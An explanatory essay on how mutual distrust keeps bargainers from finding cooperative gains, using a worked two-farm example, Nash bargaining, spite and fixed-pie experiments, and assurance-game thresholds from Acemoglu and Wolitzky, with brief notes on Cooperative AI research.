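# How Mutual Distrust Affects Whether Cooperative Gains Are Found in Bargaining and Multi-Agent Games

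## Cooperative gains and the kinds of distrust

A cooperative gain is an outcome that every party prefers to what it would get without cooperating. Trade, arms reduction, joint research and river sharing all offer such gains, yet parties often miss them. Mutual distrust is one common explanation. Each party expects the others to exploit it, mislead it or back out, so it conceals what it wants, turns down good offers or stays away altogether. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers study when this happens and what prevents it.

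*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) traces this explanation to Thucydides, who thought that Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens made their war inevitable, and to Thomas Hobbes, who listed "diffidence" (an older word for distrust) among the causes of quarrel. Rousseau described two hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who may each settle for a hare because neither is sure of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does and refuse otherwise. Twentieth-century theorists assigned numbers to outcomes and probabilities to suspicions, which let them calculate how much players lose by missing a deal and how strong a suspicion must be before refusal makes sense.

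### Expected utility and the set of possible agreements

The standard calculation is expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the party likes better. A probability function gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The value of an act, in the formula of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is then

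EU = p(E₁)·u(x₁) + p(E₂)·u(x₂) + … + p(Eₙ)·u(xₙ)

where x₁ is what the party gets if event E₁ happens, and so on down the list. The theory holds that a rational party chooses the act with the highest sum. One of the entry's examples is a cook who wonders whether to crack an extra egg into an omelet: the omelet will be larger if the egg is fresh and ruined if it is rotten. Bargaining has the same form, with the other party in the place of the egg.

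Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, applied this to two people who can reach any of several agreements. He plotted each agreement on a graph with one person's utility on each axis. He also marked what each party gets if they make no deal, which later writers call the disagreement point. Negotiation researchers call one party's share of it that party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small goods. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so it should change hands. Nash's solution has Bill give up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for the pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. These figures don't show that Bill did better than Jack, because each utility scale is arbitrary, and doubling all of Jack's numbers would represent the same preferences.

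### Two farms, a well and a tractor

In a simpler case, two neighbouring farms share a well and a tractor. Farm A grows vegetables and values full use of the well at 80 and full use of the tractor at 20. Farm B grows grain and values the well at 20 and the tractor at 80. Half the use of either is worth half as much. If the farms make no deal, they get in each other's way and each gets 30. The figures are amounts of money, say hundreds of dollars a season, so we can add A's to B's. If both farms are risk-neutral, the figures can also serve as utilities.

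| Outcome | Farm A | Farm B | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Even split of well and tractor | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| A has the well, B has the tractor | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| A has the well and five eighths of the tractor | 92.5 | 30 | 62.5 |

Every way of dividing the two goods is a point in a four-cornered area. One corner gives A everything (100 for A, 0 for B) and another gives B everything (0 for A, 100 for B). At the best corner for the pair, each farm has the good it values more (80 each), and at the worst, each has the good it hardly needs (20 each). The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. Here it is two straight segments, one from B's corner to the trade at 80 each and the other from there to A's corner. Along the first, A gains well time, which B hardly needs, so B loses only 1 unit for every 4 that A gains.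 After the trade, only tractor time is left to transfer, and B loses 4 units for each unit that A gains. Since neither farm will accept less than 30, the part of the frontier open to them runs from 30 for A and 92.5 for B to 92.5 for A and 30 for B.

The even split lies well inside that line. It beats having no deal and treats the farms equally, but it wastes 60. A deal's surplus is how much it adds in total over the disagreement point, and its allocation is how the parties share that total. The even split and the trade have the same allocation, half each, but very different surpluses. Two suspicious neighbours who insist on fairness can therefore get it and still lose most of what was available. If the farms can also pay each other, they can make the trade and then share the 160 in any proportion. In Nash's solution for bargainers with money, they choose the barter with the largest total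 and then use a payment to give each the same profit.

Indivisible goods need not prevent agreement, because Nash also counted a lottery between two agreements as an agreement. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a similar argument from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth *d* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If they instead draw lots at the same odds, they can expect *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each saves *c*. This works only if both countries accept the same estimate of *p* and the loser of the draw hands over the territory.

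Nash's model excludes such worries by assumption. His bargainers know each other's tastes fully, and neither can affect the other's welfare without consent. So Jack cannot pretend to be fond of his pen, and Bill cannot take the pen and keep the whip. Distrust arises when these assumptions are relaxed.

### Distrust of motives, of statements and of performance

Distrust of motives is the belief that the other party may prefer to exploit or harm even a cooperative partner. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines "mistrust" in nearly the same way, as the belief that the other side is untrustworthy, "or prefers to exploit one's cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*). Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this distrust with two types of player. A normal player prefers to be peaceful towards a peaceful opponent, while a bad player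 is aggressive whatever the opponent does. The level of mistrust is the probability that the opponent is bad.

Suppose farm A suspects that B wants to buy A's land cheaply and would be glad to see A fail. Giving up the tractor then looks dangerous to A, because B might pump the well dry at planting time, even if that hurt its own crop, and leave A with nothing to fall back on. Better terms would not help, since A doubts that B wants A to prosper at all.

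Distrust of statements is the belief that the other party may misreport its preferences or the facts. It blocks the trade less directly, because the well is worth 80 to A whatever B wants, but it can still do so in two ways. First, A may doubt what B says about the facts. Suppose B measured the water level last autumn and now assures A that the well will last through August. If A thinks B may be lying, B's willingness to give up the well is a sign that the well may not last. Second, each may fear that the other will lie about its preferences. If B learns how badly A needs water, B can claim to need it just as badly and hold out for terms that leave A with little more than 30. A therefore keeps quiet about the water, and B keeps quiet about the tractor for the same reason. Both say that the two things matter equally to them, and they end up with the even split, which loses them a combined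 60 even though neither refused to cooperate.

Distrust of performance is the belief that the other party may not carry out its side of a deal. It is acute when one party has to perform first. Suppose the tractor matters in April and the well in July. A then has to give up the tractor and rely on B to leave the water alone three months later. If B takes seven eighths of the water anyway, A ends the season with 10 and B with 97.5. A can fear this without thinking B malicious or dishonest, because B may agree sincerely in April and change its mind in a drought. B may also be willing but incompetent, for example if its hired hand forgets to shut off the pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* counts competence and willingness as separate things that a trusting person relies on, and adds that the person must accept being vulnerable to the other.

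Clifton uses "greed" for what a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner instead of cooperating too, and "fear" for what a player loses by cooperating alone instead of joining in mutual refusal. With the figures above, B's greed is 97.5 − 80 = 17.5, and A's fear is 30 − 10 = 20. Even with no greed of its own, A might refuse to cooperate if it expects B to act on its greed in July.

Two of the three kinds of distrust match explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for why rational states go to war. In Clifton's summary, states may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, which matches distrust of performance, or they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, which matches distrust of statements. Neither of these requires either state to wish the other harm. Fearon's third explanation was that the stakes are indivisible, a problem Powell's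 lottery is meant to solve. Distrust of motives fits better in the tradition that Acemoglu and Wolitzky formalise, in which fear that an opponent is bad is enough to cause conflict between two normal players.

These kinds of distrust overlap in practice, since a neighbour who wants A's land also has reason to lie and break promises. They are still worth separating because a remedy for one may not reduce the others. An independent survey of the well would show whether B is telling the truth about the water, but A would have as much reason as before to doubt B's intentions. A lock on B's pump, with A holding the key, would secure the July water even if B were hostile, but it would not stop B from harming A in some other way. Trust is similarly specific, and the encyclopedia's entry quotes Russell Hardin's formula that it is generally a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X".

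### Dislike, risk aversion and correct forecasts

A neighbour who sees A turn down the trade cannot tell whether A expects B to cheat, cannot risk a bad season or simply hates B. A may also hold the fixed-pie belief, which is the assumption that one party's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss, and so never have noticed that both could gain from the trade. Expected utility at least lets us classify these reasons, because it separates beliefs (the probabilities) from preferences (the utilities).

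Distrust is a belief about what the other party will do. If A gives B a 20 per cent chance of leaving the water alone, the trade is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 to A, less than the 30 it has without a deal. At 35 per cent the trade is worth 34.5, so A should accept.

Risk aversion is a preference. A farm with heavy debts might refuse even at 35 per cent, because a season at 10 would bankrupt it. This can be represented by letting utility be the square root of money. The trade then scores about 5.2 and the certain 30 about 5.5, so the indebted farm declines, even though it has the same opinion of B as a richer farm that accepts. Philosophers dispute whether a curved utility function captures all of rational caution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, but on either view the farm's caution is separate from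 its opinion of B.

Dislike is also a preference, but it concerns how B fares. Suppose A counts each unit B gets above 30 as a loss of one unit for itself. The trade is then worth 80 − 50 = 30 to A, the same as having no deal, even if B is certain to keep its word. Strictly speaking, the trade then offers no cooperative gain, because A does not prefer it to having no deal.

In principle, an observer could tell these cases apart. The theory's representation theorems show that if a party's choices among uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms, those choices determine a single probability function for that party, and a utility function up to a change of scale. A cruder test is to offer A a bet on rainfall with the same payoffs and a known 35 per cent chance of winning. If A declines this bet too, it is cautious. If A takes the bet but still refuses to deal with B, it probably thinks B is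 less than 35 per cent likely to be honest. If A still refuses when the July water is guaranteed, the likely cause is dislike.

Everyday distrust often combines more than one kind. According to *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020), to distrust a person is to think badly of them, whereas recognising that someone can't be relied on to be gregarious need not insult their character. Many philosophers therefore want an account of trust that explains why a broken promise feels like betrayal and a broken alarm clock does not. Bargaining models use a narrower idea of trust, close to what the encyclopedia's entry on trust calls risk-assessment views, in which trusting someone means judging the risk of relying on them to be low. This leaves out the sense of betrayal, but it is enough for the farm calculation.

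A belief that the other party will behave badly may be true. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that their analysis is the same whether the probability of a bad opponent is the real one or only the one the other player assigns, for whatever reason. But the effect of acting on the belief depends on whether it is true. If B would have drained the well, the 80 was never available to A, and A avoids losing 20 by refusing. If B would have kept its word, each farm loses 50 because A refused. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states often make this mistake because policy-makers misjudge the opponent's motives even though the two sides' preferences are compatible.

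In an intermediate case, A may have sound evidence that four in five neighbours like B break such deals, although B itself would keep this one. The encyclopedia's entry calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the person really is trustworthy. The same distinction applies to distrust. A's distrust here is justified but not well-grounded, and its refusal still loses the two farms a combined 100. Better reasoning would not recover the loss, because neither farm has reasoned badly. B would need some way to show that it keeps its deals, or the deal would have to be safe for A even with a neighbour who breaks them.

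### Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that works on problems of this kind. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as research aimed at helping individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes the parties' preferences as given, whereas AI alignment aims to make a machine's preferences what its human principal intends. The paper's agenda has four headings: understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities; communication, which includes overcoming mistrust and deception; commitment, which deals with the temptation to renege; and institutions, the norms, legal systems and other structures that support cooperation from outside. These correspond loosely to the farm example. Understanding bears most on motives, communication on statements and commitment on performance, while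 an institution such as a water court could help with any of them. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car may be willing to make room, but only if the first commits to moving along and not staying in its lane.

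## Opposed interests, real and believed

If two parties' interests are completely opposed, no deal can benefit both, so reducing distrust would not help them. Complete opposition is rare, though, and a party that wrongly believes it faces such opposition can lose as much as one that fears the other will break a promise.

Interests are fully opposed when one party's utility function is a negative multiple of the other's plus a constant. If u is A's utility function and v is B's, then for every outcome x

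v(x) = −k·u(x) + c, with k greater than 0.

On Nash's graph of the two utilities, all the outcomes then lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, so any gain for A comes with a loss for B at a constant rate.

The usual name for this is a zero-sum game. In *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Abram Demski objects that nobody can add up two people's utilities without first deciding how to compare their scales. He uses the game of matching pennies, in which Alice wins if both players name the same side of a coin and Bob wins if they name different sides. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the payoffs always add up to 1. Multiplying Alice's payoffs by 100 doesn't change her preferences, but the payoffs then add up to 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins. The players' interests are as opposed as before, and the outcomes still lie on a downward-sloping line when one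 player's payoff is plotted against the other's. Demski prefers the term "completely adversarial", which he defines as a game in which no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other.

The old name also makes it easy to confuse resources with utilities. If a thief can get very little for a stolen wedding ring, both he and the owner may prefer that she buys it back. Yet theft looks zero-sum because it only moves property from one person to another.

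### Why some shared preference nearly always exists

If interests are not fully opposed and neither party is indifferent among all the outcomes, there are always two lotteries that both parties rank in the same order. The graph is enough to prove this. A coin toss between two outcomes lies halfway between their points, and other odds give the other positions on the line joining them. Lotteries over three or more outcomes fill in any area the points enclose.

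If all the outcomes lie on one straight line, the line must slope upwards, because a horizontal or vertical line would make one party indifferent among all the outcomes, and a downward slope would mean full opposition. Both parties therefore prefer the points higher up. If the outcomes do not all lie on one line, some three of them form a triangle. For any point inside the triangle, another point slightly above and to the right is also inside it and is better for both parties. Each of these points is a lottery, so the parties agree on which of the two lotteries they prefer.

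Whether a game is completely adversarial can depend on whether the players can use lotteries. Suppose there are only three outcomes, worth 10 to A and 0 to B, 0 to A and 10 to B, and 6 to each. If the players cannot randomise, this game is completely adversarial by Demski's definition, because no outcome is better for both than another. Once they can, both prefer the certain 6 to a coin toss between the other two outcomes, which is worth 5 to each, so the game is no longer completely adversarial. Demski concludes that if players may randomise, the only completely adversarial two-player games are those whose payoffs lie on a downward-sloping straight line.

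In the example of the two farms, whether the farms are fully opposed depends on which deals they consider. If they consider only deals that split the well and the tractor in the same proportion, a share x of both for A is worth 100x to A and leaves B with 100(1 − x), so the farms are fully opposed. If they also consider trading the well for the tractor, they are no longer fully opposed, because both prefer the trade, which is worth 80 to each, to tossing a coin for everything, which is worth 50 to each.

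The proof doesn't guarantee that the parties can improve on what they have. Two farms that have already traded both prefer the result to an even split, but no available outcome is better for both than 80 each. Similarly, two nuclear powers can disagree about every border and still both prefer not to destroy each other, but if neither was going to attack, that shared preference gives them no new deal to make.

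If a player believes that interests are fully opposed, it also seems sensible to choose the act whose worst result is least bad, since the opponent's best result would be the player's own worst. Game theorists call this minimax reasoning. If farm A reasons this way, it refuses the trade, because B could take most of the July water and leave A with 10, which is less than the 30 A gets with no deal. A commenter on Demski's post thought that the most common mistake the term "zero-sum" causes is applying minimax reasoning where it doesn't belong.

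### Spite

Parties can also be opposed because they care about each other's losses. Let a and b be the money that farms A and B earn, and suppose that A's utility is

a − s·b

where s is zero or more and measures A's spite. With no deal, A's utility is 30 − 30s. Now suppose B proposes that A take half of the well, while B takes the other half and the whole tractor. A would earn 40 and B 90. A accepts only if 40 − 90s is at least 30 − 30s, which means that s is at most 1/6. A farm with s = 1/5, which would pay 1 to cost its neighbour 5, therefore turns down a deal that would raise its income by a third.

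The trade at 80 each gives A a utility of 80 − 80s, which is more than 30 − 30s for any s below 1. In general, A accepts a deal that benefits both farms if s is no greater than A's gain divided by B's gain. How the surplus is divided therefore matters more than its size. At s = 1/5, A rejects the deal at 40 and 90, which adds 70 in total, but accepts the even split, which adds only 40. An observer who sees A turn down the larger surplus might think that A negotiates badly or believes in equality on principle.

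If B is spiteful as well, with utility b − t·a, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from both ends. Without spite, the farms could agree on any point of the Pareto frontier that gives A between 30 and 92.5. If s and t are both 1/2, neither farm will accept a deal in which the other gains more than twice what it gains itself, so A must get between about 58 and 86, which still allows the trade that gives each farm 80.

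Full opposition arises when s times t equals 1, because B's utility is then −t times A's, as the definition requires. This is true when s = t = 1, where each farm cares only about the difference between their incomes, and also when s = 2 and t = 1/2. When s times t is greater than 1, the farms have shared preferences again, but harmful ones. If s and t are both 2, each farm's utility is −80 under the trade and −30 with no deal, so both prefer no deal even though it leaves them poorer.

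Much weaker spite can make B dangerous to deal with. Suppose that after the trade B could pump the well dry, which would lower its own payoff by 20 and A's by 80. B prefers to do this if 60 is more than 80 − 80t, that is, if t is above 1/4. A farm with t = 1/2 would therefore sign the trade willingly and then sabotage it, because it values the harm to A more than the 20 it loses. So B's willingness to sign gives A little reason to trust B's motives.

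### How a mistaken belief hides the trade

Now suppose that neither farm is spiteful, but A wrongly assumes that B, like A, values the well at 80 and the tractor at 20. If A takes a share w of the well and r of the tractor, it earns 80w + 20r. A believes that B then earns 80(1 − w) + 20(1 − r), which is 100 minus A's earnings, so every split seems to A to total 100.

| Split | A earns | B earns | What A thinks B earns |
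|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A has the well, B the tractor | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| A has the tractor, B the well | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A has half the well, B the rest | 40 | 90 | 60 |

This example illustrates the fixed-pie belief with numbers. A still sees a reason to make some deal, since 50 is better than 30. But A thinks the trade would give B only 20, when B could have 30 by walking away, so A doesn't suggest it. If B makes the matching mistake and assumes that A cares mostly about the tractor, B also sees the trade as 80 for itself and 20 for its neighbour. Neither farm then proposes the best deal available, because each thinks it would leave the other worse off than no deal.

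A can make this mistake without thinking badly of B, but distrust makes it harder to correct. If B proposes the trade, then by A's figures B would be worse off than with no deal. A trusting neighbour would infer that B values the tractor more than expected, while a suspicious one may infer that B knows something about the well that A doesn't.

### Experiments on the fixed-pie belief

The psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found in two studies (*Social perception in negotiation*, 1990) that most people entered a negotiation expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise as they talked, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

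*To Err is Human* (Drake, 1995), a dissertation on international negotiation, describes the method. The researchers had 180 people play the buyer or seller of a car and settle four issues (financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate), each with five options. Two issues were worth more to one side and two to the other, so the pair could gain by trading them, as the farms can with the well and the tractor. At the start, after five minutes and at the end, each negotiator estimated what every option was worth to the other side.

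Negotiators with the fixed-pie belief assumed that the other side's payoffs were their own in reverse. For instance, a seller whose earnings on financing rose from nothing to $4,000 guessed that the buyer's fell from $4,000 to nothing in the same steps. According to Drake, nearly all participants made this mistake. They then competed for the best result on every issue, and neither side earned as much as it could have.

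Those estimates may not reflect what negotiators really believed, since someone who knows only their own payoffs has to write something down and may use the mirror image of those payoffs as a placeholder. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie found the same assumption in rating scales and in remarks that negotiators made while thinking aloud, which partly answers this objection. The evidence that early learning causes higher earnings is weaker, because people who quickly work out what the other side wants may also be better at negotiating in other ways.

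Negotiators can also miss an agreement when both sides want the same thing. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) gives the example of a company that wants more staff training so that its workers can do more kinds of job, and workers who want more training for job security. The workers expect management to resist, so they ask for less than they want, and the two sides compromise on an amount that neither prefers. Thompson ran a simulation with eight issues, on two of which the parties had identical preferences. Bazerman reports that 39 per cent of pairs failed to reach the shared best outcome on at least one of those two. Pairs who did reach it often thought they had beaten the other side.

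Thompson and Hastie call this second mistake the incompatibility error, and they found that it was unrelated to the fixed-pie error. If a general suspicion of other people caused both errors, the same negotiators would probably make both. The finding is therefore some evidence, though not very strong, that the errors come from misjudging particular interests rather than from a distrustful temperament.

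Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, pooled 32 experiments on agreements that were worse for both parties than another readily available one. They concluded that such agreements are pervasive, and found that people sometimes settle for one even when they realise that their interests are compatible. So correcting the belief isn't always enough. One possible reason is that a negotiator pretends to want something else in order to get something in return for "conceding" it, which can leave both sides with the outcome the negotiator only pretended to want.

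The belief also varies with the setting. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that the parties exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned more in total when at least one side was a team than when both were individuals. Teams of friends did worse at this than teams of people who weren't friends. Earlier studies had looked only at Western negotiators, so Drake asked whether the fixed-pie belief was peculiar to them. She found that cultural orientation (how far a person puts the group before the individual) affected such errors, but no more than other features of the negotiation did.

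Adding parties may help too. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Multiparty Negotiations and the Fixed Pie Perception*, Laurie Weingart, a researcher on a 2020 study, explains that multiparty negotiators found effective agreements as often as pairs did because the setting "breaks the fixed pie assumption". One reason it might help is that three parties can't all be fully opposed to one another. If B's and C's utilities are each a negative multiple of A's plus a constant, then B's is a positive multiple of C's plus a constant, so B and C want exactly the same thing. Even when three parties divide a fixed sum of money, any two can gain at the expense of the third, so each has some reason to ask what the others want.

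### Zero-sum beliefs and threat

Outside negotiation, psychologists study a broader version of this belief. Davidai and Tepper (2023), in *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, define it as the belief that one party's gains inevitably come at others' expense, whatever the actual distribution of resources. Their review covers beliefs about immigration, trade, status, college grades and love. For example, students who have just seen many high grades given out expect the next grade to be lower, although nothing limits the number of high grades. People also apply the belief to ordinary purchases. In *Win–Win Denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2021), participants read about simple exchanges and judged whether each side ended up better off, and many denied that both did.

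Some researchers treat zero-sum thinking as a general view of life, and others as a judgement about one subject at a time. Davidai and Tepper think that people hold both kinds of belief and that each can contribute to the other. They cite a finding that men who perceived discrimination against men became more likely to think that women gain at men's expense, but their zero-sum beliefs about society in general did not change. This suggests that a remedy aimed at one relationship is more likely to work than an attempt to change someone's whole outlook.

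Davidai and Tepper trace zero-sum beliefs to threat, to real or imagined scarcity, and to conditions that prevent people from thinking carefully. Threat is the cause closest to distrust. Negotiators are more likely to see a negotiation as zero-sum when they expect a competitive counterpart than when they expect a warm and cooperative one. So a party that distrusts the other side's motives from the start may come to believe that there are no joint gains, and stop looking for them. Zero-sum beliefs can also lead to distrust. If A is convinced that whatever helps B must hurt A, then A will expect B to hurt it even if B is only pursuing its own interests.

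Bazerman quotes an argument that the American congressman Floyd Spence made about SALT, the Cold War nuclear arms talks. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept a treaty only if it served their interests, and that a treaty in their interests couldn't be in America's. The first premise is sound, since a state is unlikely to sign a treaty that it expects to make it worse off. The second assumes that the two countries' interests were fully opposed, but both had an interest in avoiding nuclear war. Together, the premises rule out every treaty that the Russians might accept, whatever its terms.

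People who hold zero-sum beliefs do not always apply them consistently. Studies that Davidai and Tepper review find that people tend to think other countries gain at their own country's expense, but not that their own country gains at the expense of others. Someone who believed the countries' interests were fully opposed would have to believe both. The asymmetry looks more like a fear of being exploited, which would make some "zero-sum" beliefs closer to distrust of motives than to a mistaken belief that the total gains are fixed. Evidence about B's priorities might then do little to reassure A, who would want to know what B intends.

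The belief that the parties' interests are opposed is sometimes correct. Bazerman allows that a negotiation over price alone is a contest over a fixed resource. Even there, the parties' interests conflict only over which price to set. If the buyer values a ring more than the seller does, both prefer a sale at a price between their two valuations to no sale.

### Identical values and the trust bottleneck

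Even parties who want exactly the same thing can fail to cooperate, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in the comments on his LessWrong post *Distributed vs centralized agents*. Wei Dai had suggested there that agents with the same values should find coordination much easier, since they would have no reason to lie to each other. Ngo replied that sharing values is different from trusting each other, and gave the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but cannot act together to remove him.

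Wei Dai rejected the example, answering that those citizens are mostly selfish and each would prefer that others take the risk. He meant two AI systems with the same utility function over whole histories of the world. In the fixed-pie example, by contrast, A thinks that B shares its taste for well water, but each farm wants the water for itself, so the same taste would put them in conflict. Agents with the same values in Wei Dai's sense do not care which of them has the water.

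Ngo agreed that the citizens were only the closest real-world case, but he maintained that agents with identical values could still face a "trust bottleneck" because they might not be certain that their values are identical. Each would then prefer, other things being equal, to hold resources itself. This brings back problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

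For example, two conservation trusts might both want a wetland to recover, without caring which of them restores it. Each owns machines that would do 100 units of good if it kept them and 150 if the other trust had them, because the other has the staff to run them. Swapping would do 300 units of good instead of 200. But each trust thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is a front for a property developer, in which case the machines it handed over would do the wetland no good. Each therefore expects 90 units of good (0.6 × 150) from handing its machines over and 100 from keeping them, so they don't swap. Each would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other was a real conservation trust to swap.

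One objection is that none of this is new. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games of incomplete information, in which players are unsure of one another's utility functions. Each player has a type, which includes its preferences, and the others assign probabilities to its possible types. The two trusts fit this framework easily, as do the normal and bad players in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of mistrust. Only the simpler models in standard game theory leave out uncertainty about utility functions, although a commenter on Ngo's post said that the theory generally does.

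The objection seems right about the bottleneck. Ngo also makes a larger claim, that game theory is the wrong framework for studying groups because it derives each agent's strategy from its ultimate goals. He argues that in practice groups instil habits such as honesty in their members, and he points to honesty boxes in small towns, where customers pay for unguarded goods. Wei Dai thinks ordinary game theory can explain those too, since a thief runs a small risk of being seen and losing his reputation. Whoever is right, the trust bottleneck doesn't support Ngo's larger claim, because a standard game-theoretic model produces that bottleneck.

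A game of incomplete information does not explain where the 40 per cent came from or how the trusts might reduce it. Both trusts have to be reassured. If the first becomes certain of the second while the second remains only 60 per cent sure of the first, the first hands over its machines, the second keeps its own, and the wetland gains 250.

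## How much distrust makes cooperation irrational

The conservation trusts only had to judge what kind of organisation they were dealing with. In an assurance game, a player who cooperates alone does worse than by refusing, so it also has to predict what the other will do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky calculate how much distrust makes refusing the better choice.

### The threshold in an assurance game

In their version, the two players choose at the same time. A normal player's payoffs are as follows, with *g* below 1 and *l* above 0.

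| | The other cooperates | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −*l* |
| Refuse | *g* | 0 |

Because *g* is below 1, a normal player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator. Farm B, by contrast, could earn more by taking the water than by keeping its word. A bad player, or committed refuser, refuses no matter what the other player does.

Let *m* be the chance that the other player is a committed refuser, and suppose that it will cooperate if it is normal. Cooperating is then worth (1 − *m*) − *ml*, and refusing is worth (1 − *m*)*g*. Cooperating is at least as good if

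*m* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the threshold is *m* = 1/3. Cooperating is worth more than refusing at *m* = 0.3 (0.4 versus 0.35) but less at *m* = 0.4 (0.2 versus 0.3).

The formula compares the losses from two mistakes. A player who refuses someone who would have cooperated loses 1 − *g*, and a player who cooperates with a refuser loses *l*. If the two losses are equal, cooperating is rational up to a 50 per cent chance of meeting a committed refuser.

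| *g* | *l* | Highest tolerable *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9% |

Scholars of international relations call *g* the first-strike advantage and *l* the second-strike disadvantage. Both depend on factors such as geography and military technology. They also depend on how much peace is worth, because payoffs are scaled so that the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual refusal is 1. If that difference doubles before scaling and the other payoffs stay the same, *g* and *l* both halve. In the main example they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the threshold rises from 33 to 60 per cent.

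### Why one side's trust is not enough

Suppose both players know that A is normal, but A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is a committed refuser. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, A refuses. B knows what A thinks, so B expects a refusal and refuses too, despite being sure that A is normal. More evidence of A's good character would not change B's choice. By contrast, if only one of the conservation trusts had been convinced, it would still have handed over its machines.

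This depends on B knowing that A is suspicious. If B wrongly believed that A trusted it, B would cooperate alone and lose 1.

Even complete trust in each other's motives doesn't guarantee cooperation. Rousseau's hunters could end up with hares even if each knew that the other preferred stag. Suppose both players are certain that the other is normal, but each expects the other to refuse. Each then gets 0 by refusing and −1 by cooperating, so both refuse, as each expected. Mutual refusal is therefore always an equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. If *m* is at or below the threshold for both players, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

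A player's decision depends on the total chance that the other will refuse, whether from hostility or fear. In the main example, cooperating is rational for A only if B will cooperate with probability at least 2/3. If A thinks B is 20 per cent likely to be a committed refuser, the chance that a normal B refuses out of fear can be at most 1 in 6.

Risk dominance, as John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called it, is a standard way to compare the two equilibria when players have no particular reason to expect either. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Cooperation is risk-dominant if 1 − *g* is greater than *l*, or equivalently, if the threshold is above 1/2. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, a player facing such an opponent expects 0.25 from refusing and 0 from cooperating, so refusal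 is risk-dominant even though both players prefer mutual cooperation.

Two old friends with good reason to expect cooperation from each other can cooperate, even if each would refuse with someone who decided by coin toss. This coin-toss test, called risk dominance, is more useful for strangers, and in some models where players have slight doubts, it determines whether cooperation is possible at all.

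### Moving first

Now suppose A moves first and B replies after observing A's move. When A cooperates, there is a chance *e* of a misperception, meaning that B sees the move as hostile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume for simplicity that a refusal never looks like cooperation.

Suppose also that a normal B answers in kind, cooperating if it sees cooperation and refusing if it sees a refusal. If A refuses, B refuses too and A gets 0. If A cooperates, A gets 1 when B is normal and sees the move correctly, and −*l* otherwise. A should therefore cooperate if (1 − *m*)(1 − *e*) is at least *l*/(1 + *l*), which gives the threshold

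*m* ≤ 1 − *l* / ((1 + *l*)(1 − *e*))

With *l* = 1 and *e* = 0.1, A can tolerate a 4/9 chance that B is a committed refuser, compared with 1/3 when the players move simultaneously. The threshold falls to 1/3 at *e* = 1/4 and to zero at *e* = 1/2, where A has nothing to gain by cooperating even with a B that it trusts completely.

The farm example in the first section uses this formula with no misperception. On the same scale, A's payoff of 10 when B takes the water becomes −0.4, so A can tolerate up to a 5/7 chance that B will cheat.

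In general, moving in turn raises A's threshold if *e* is less than *g*/(1 + *l*). B sees A's refusal and responds to it, so A can no longer collect *g* by refusing while B cooperates. The larger *g* is, the more this helps. In Rousseau's hunt, a man who goes after a hare catches it whatever the other does, so *g* is 0 and moving in turn doesn't raise the threshold.

Taking turns also helps because mutual refusal is no longer an equilibrium if *m* is below A's new threshold. Even if B expected A to refuse, A could cooperate, and B would probably see it. A normal B would then cooperate too, without needing to judge A's motives, because A would already have acted.

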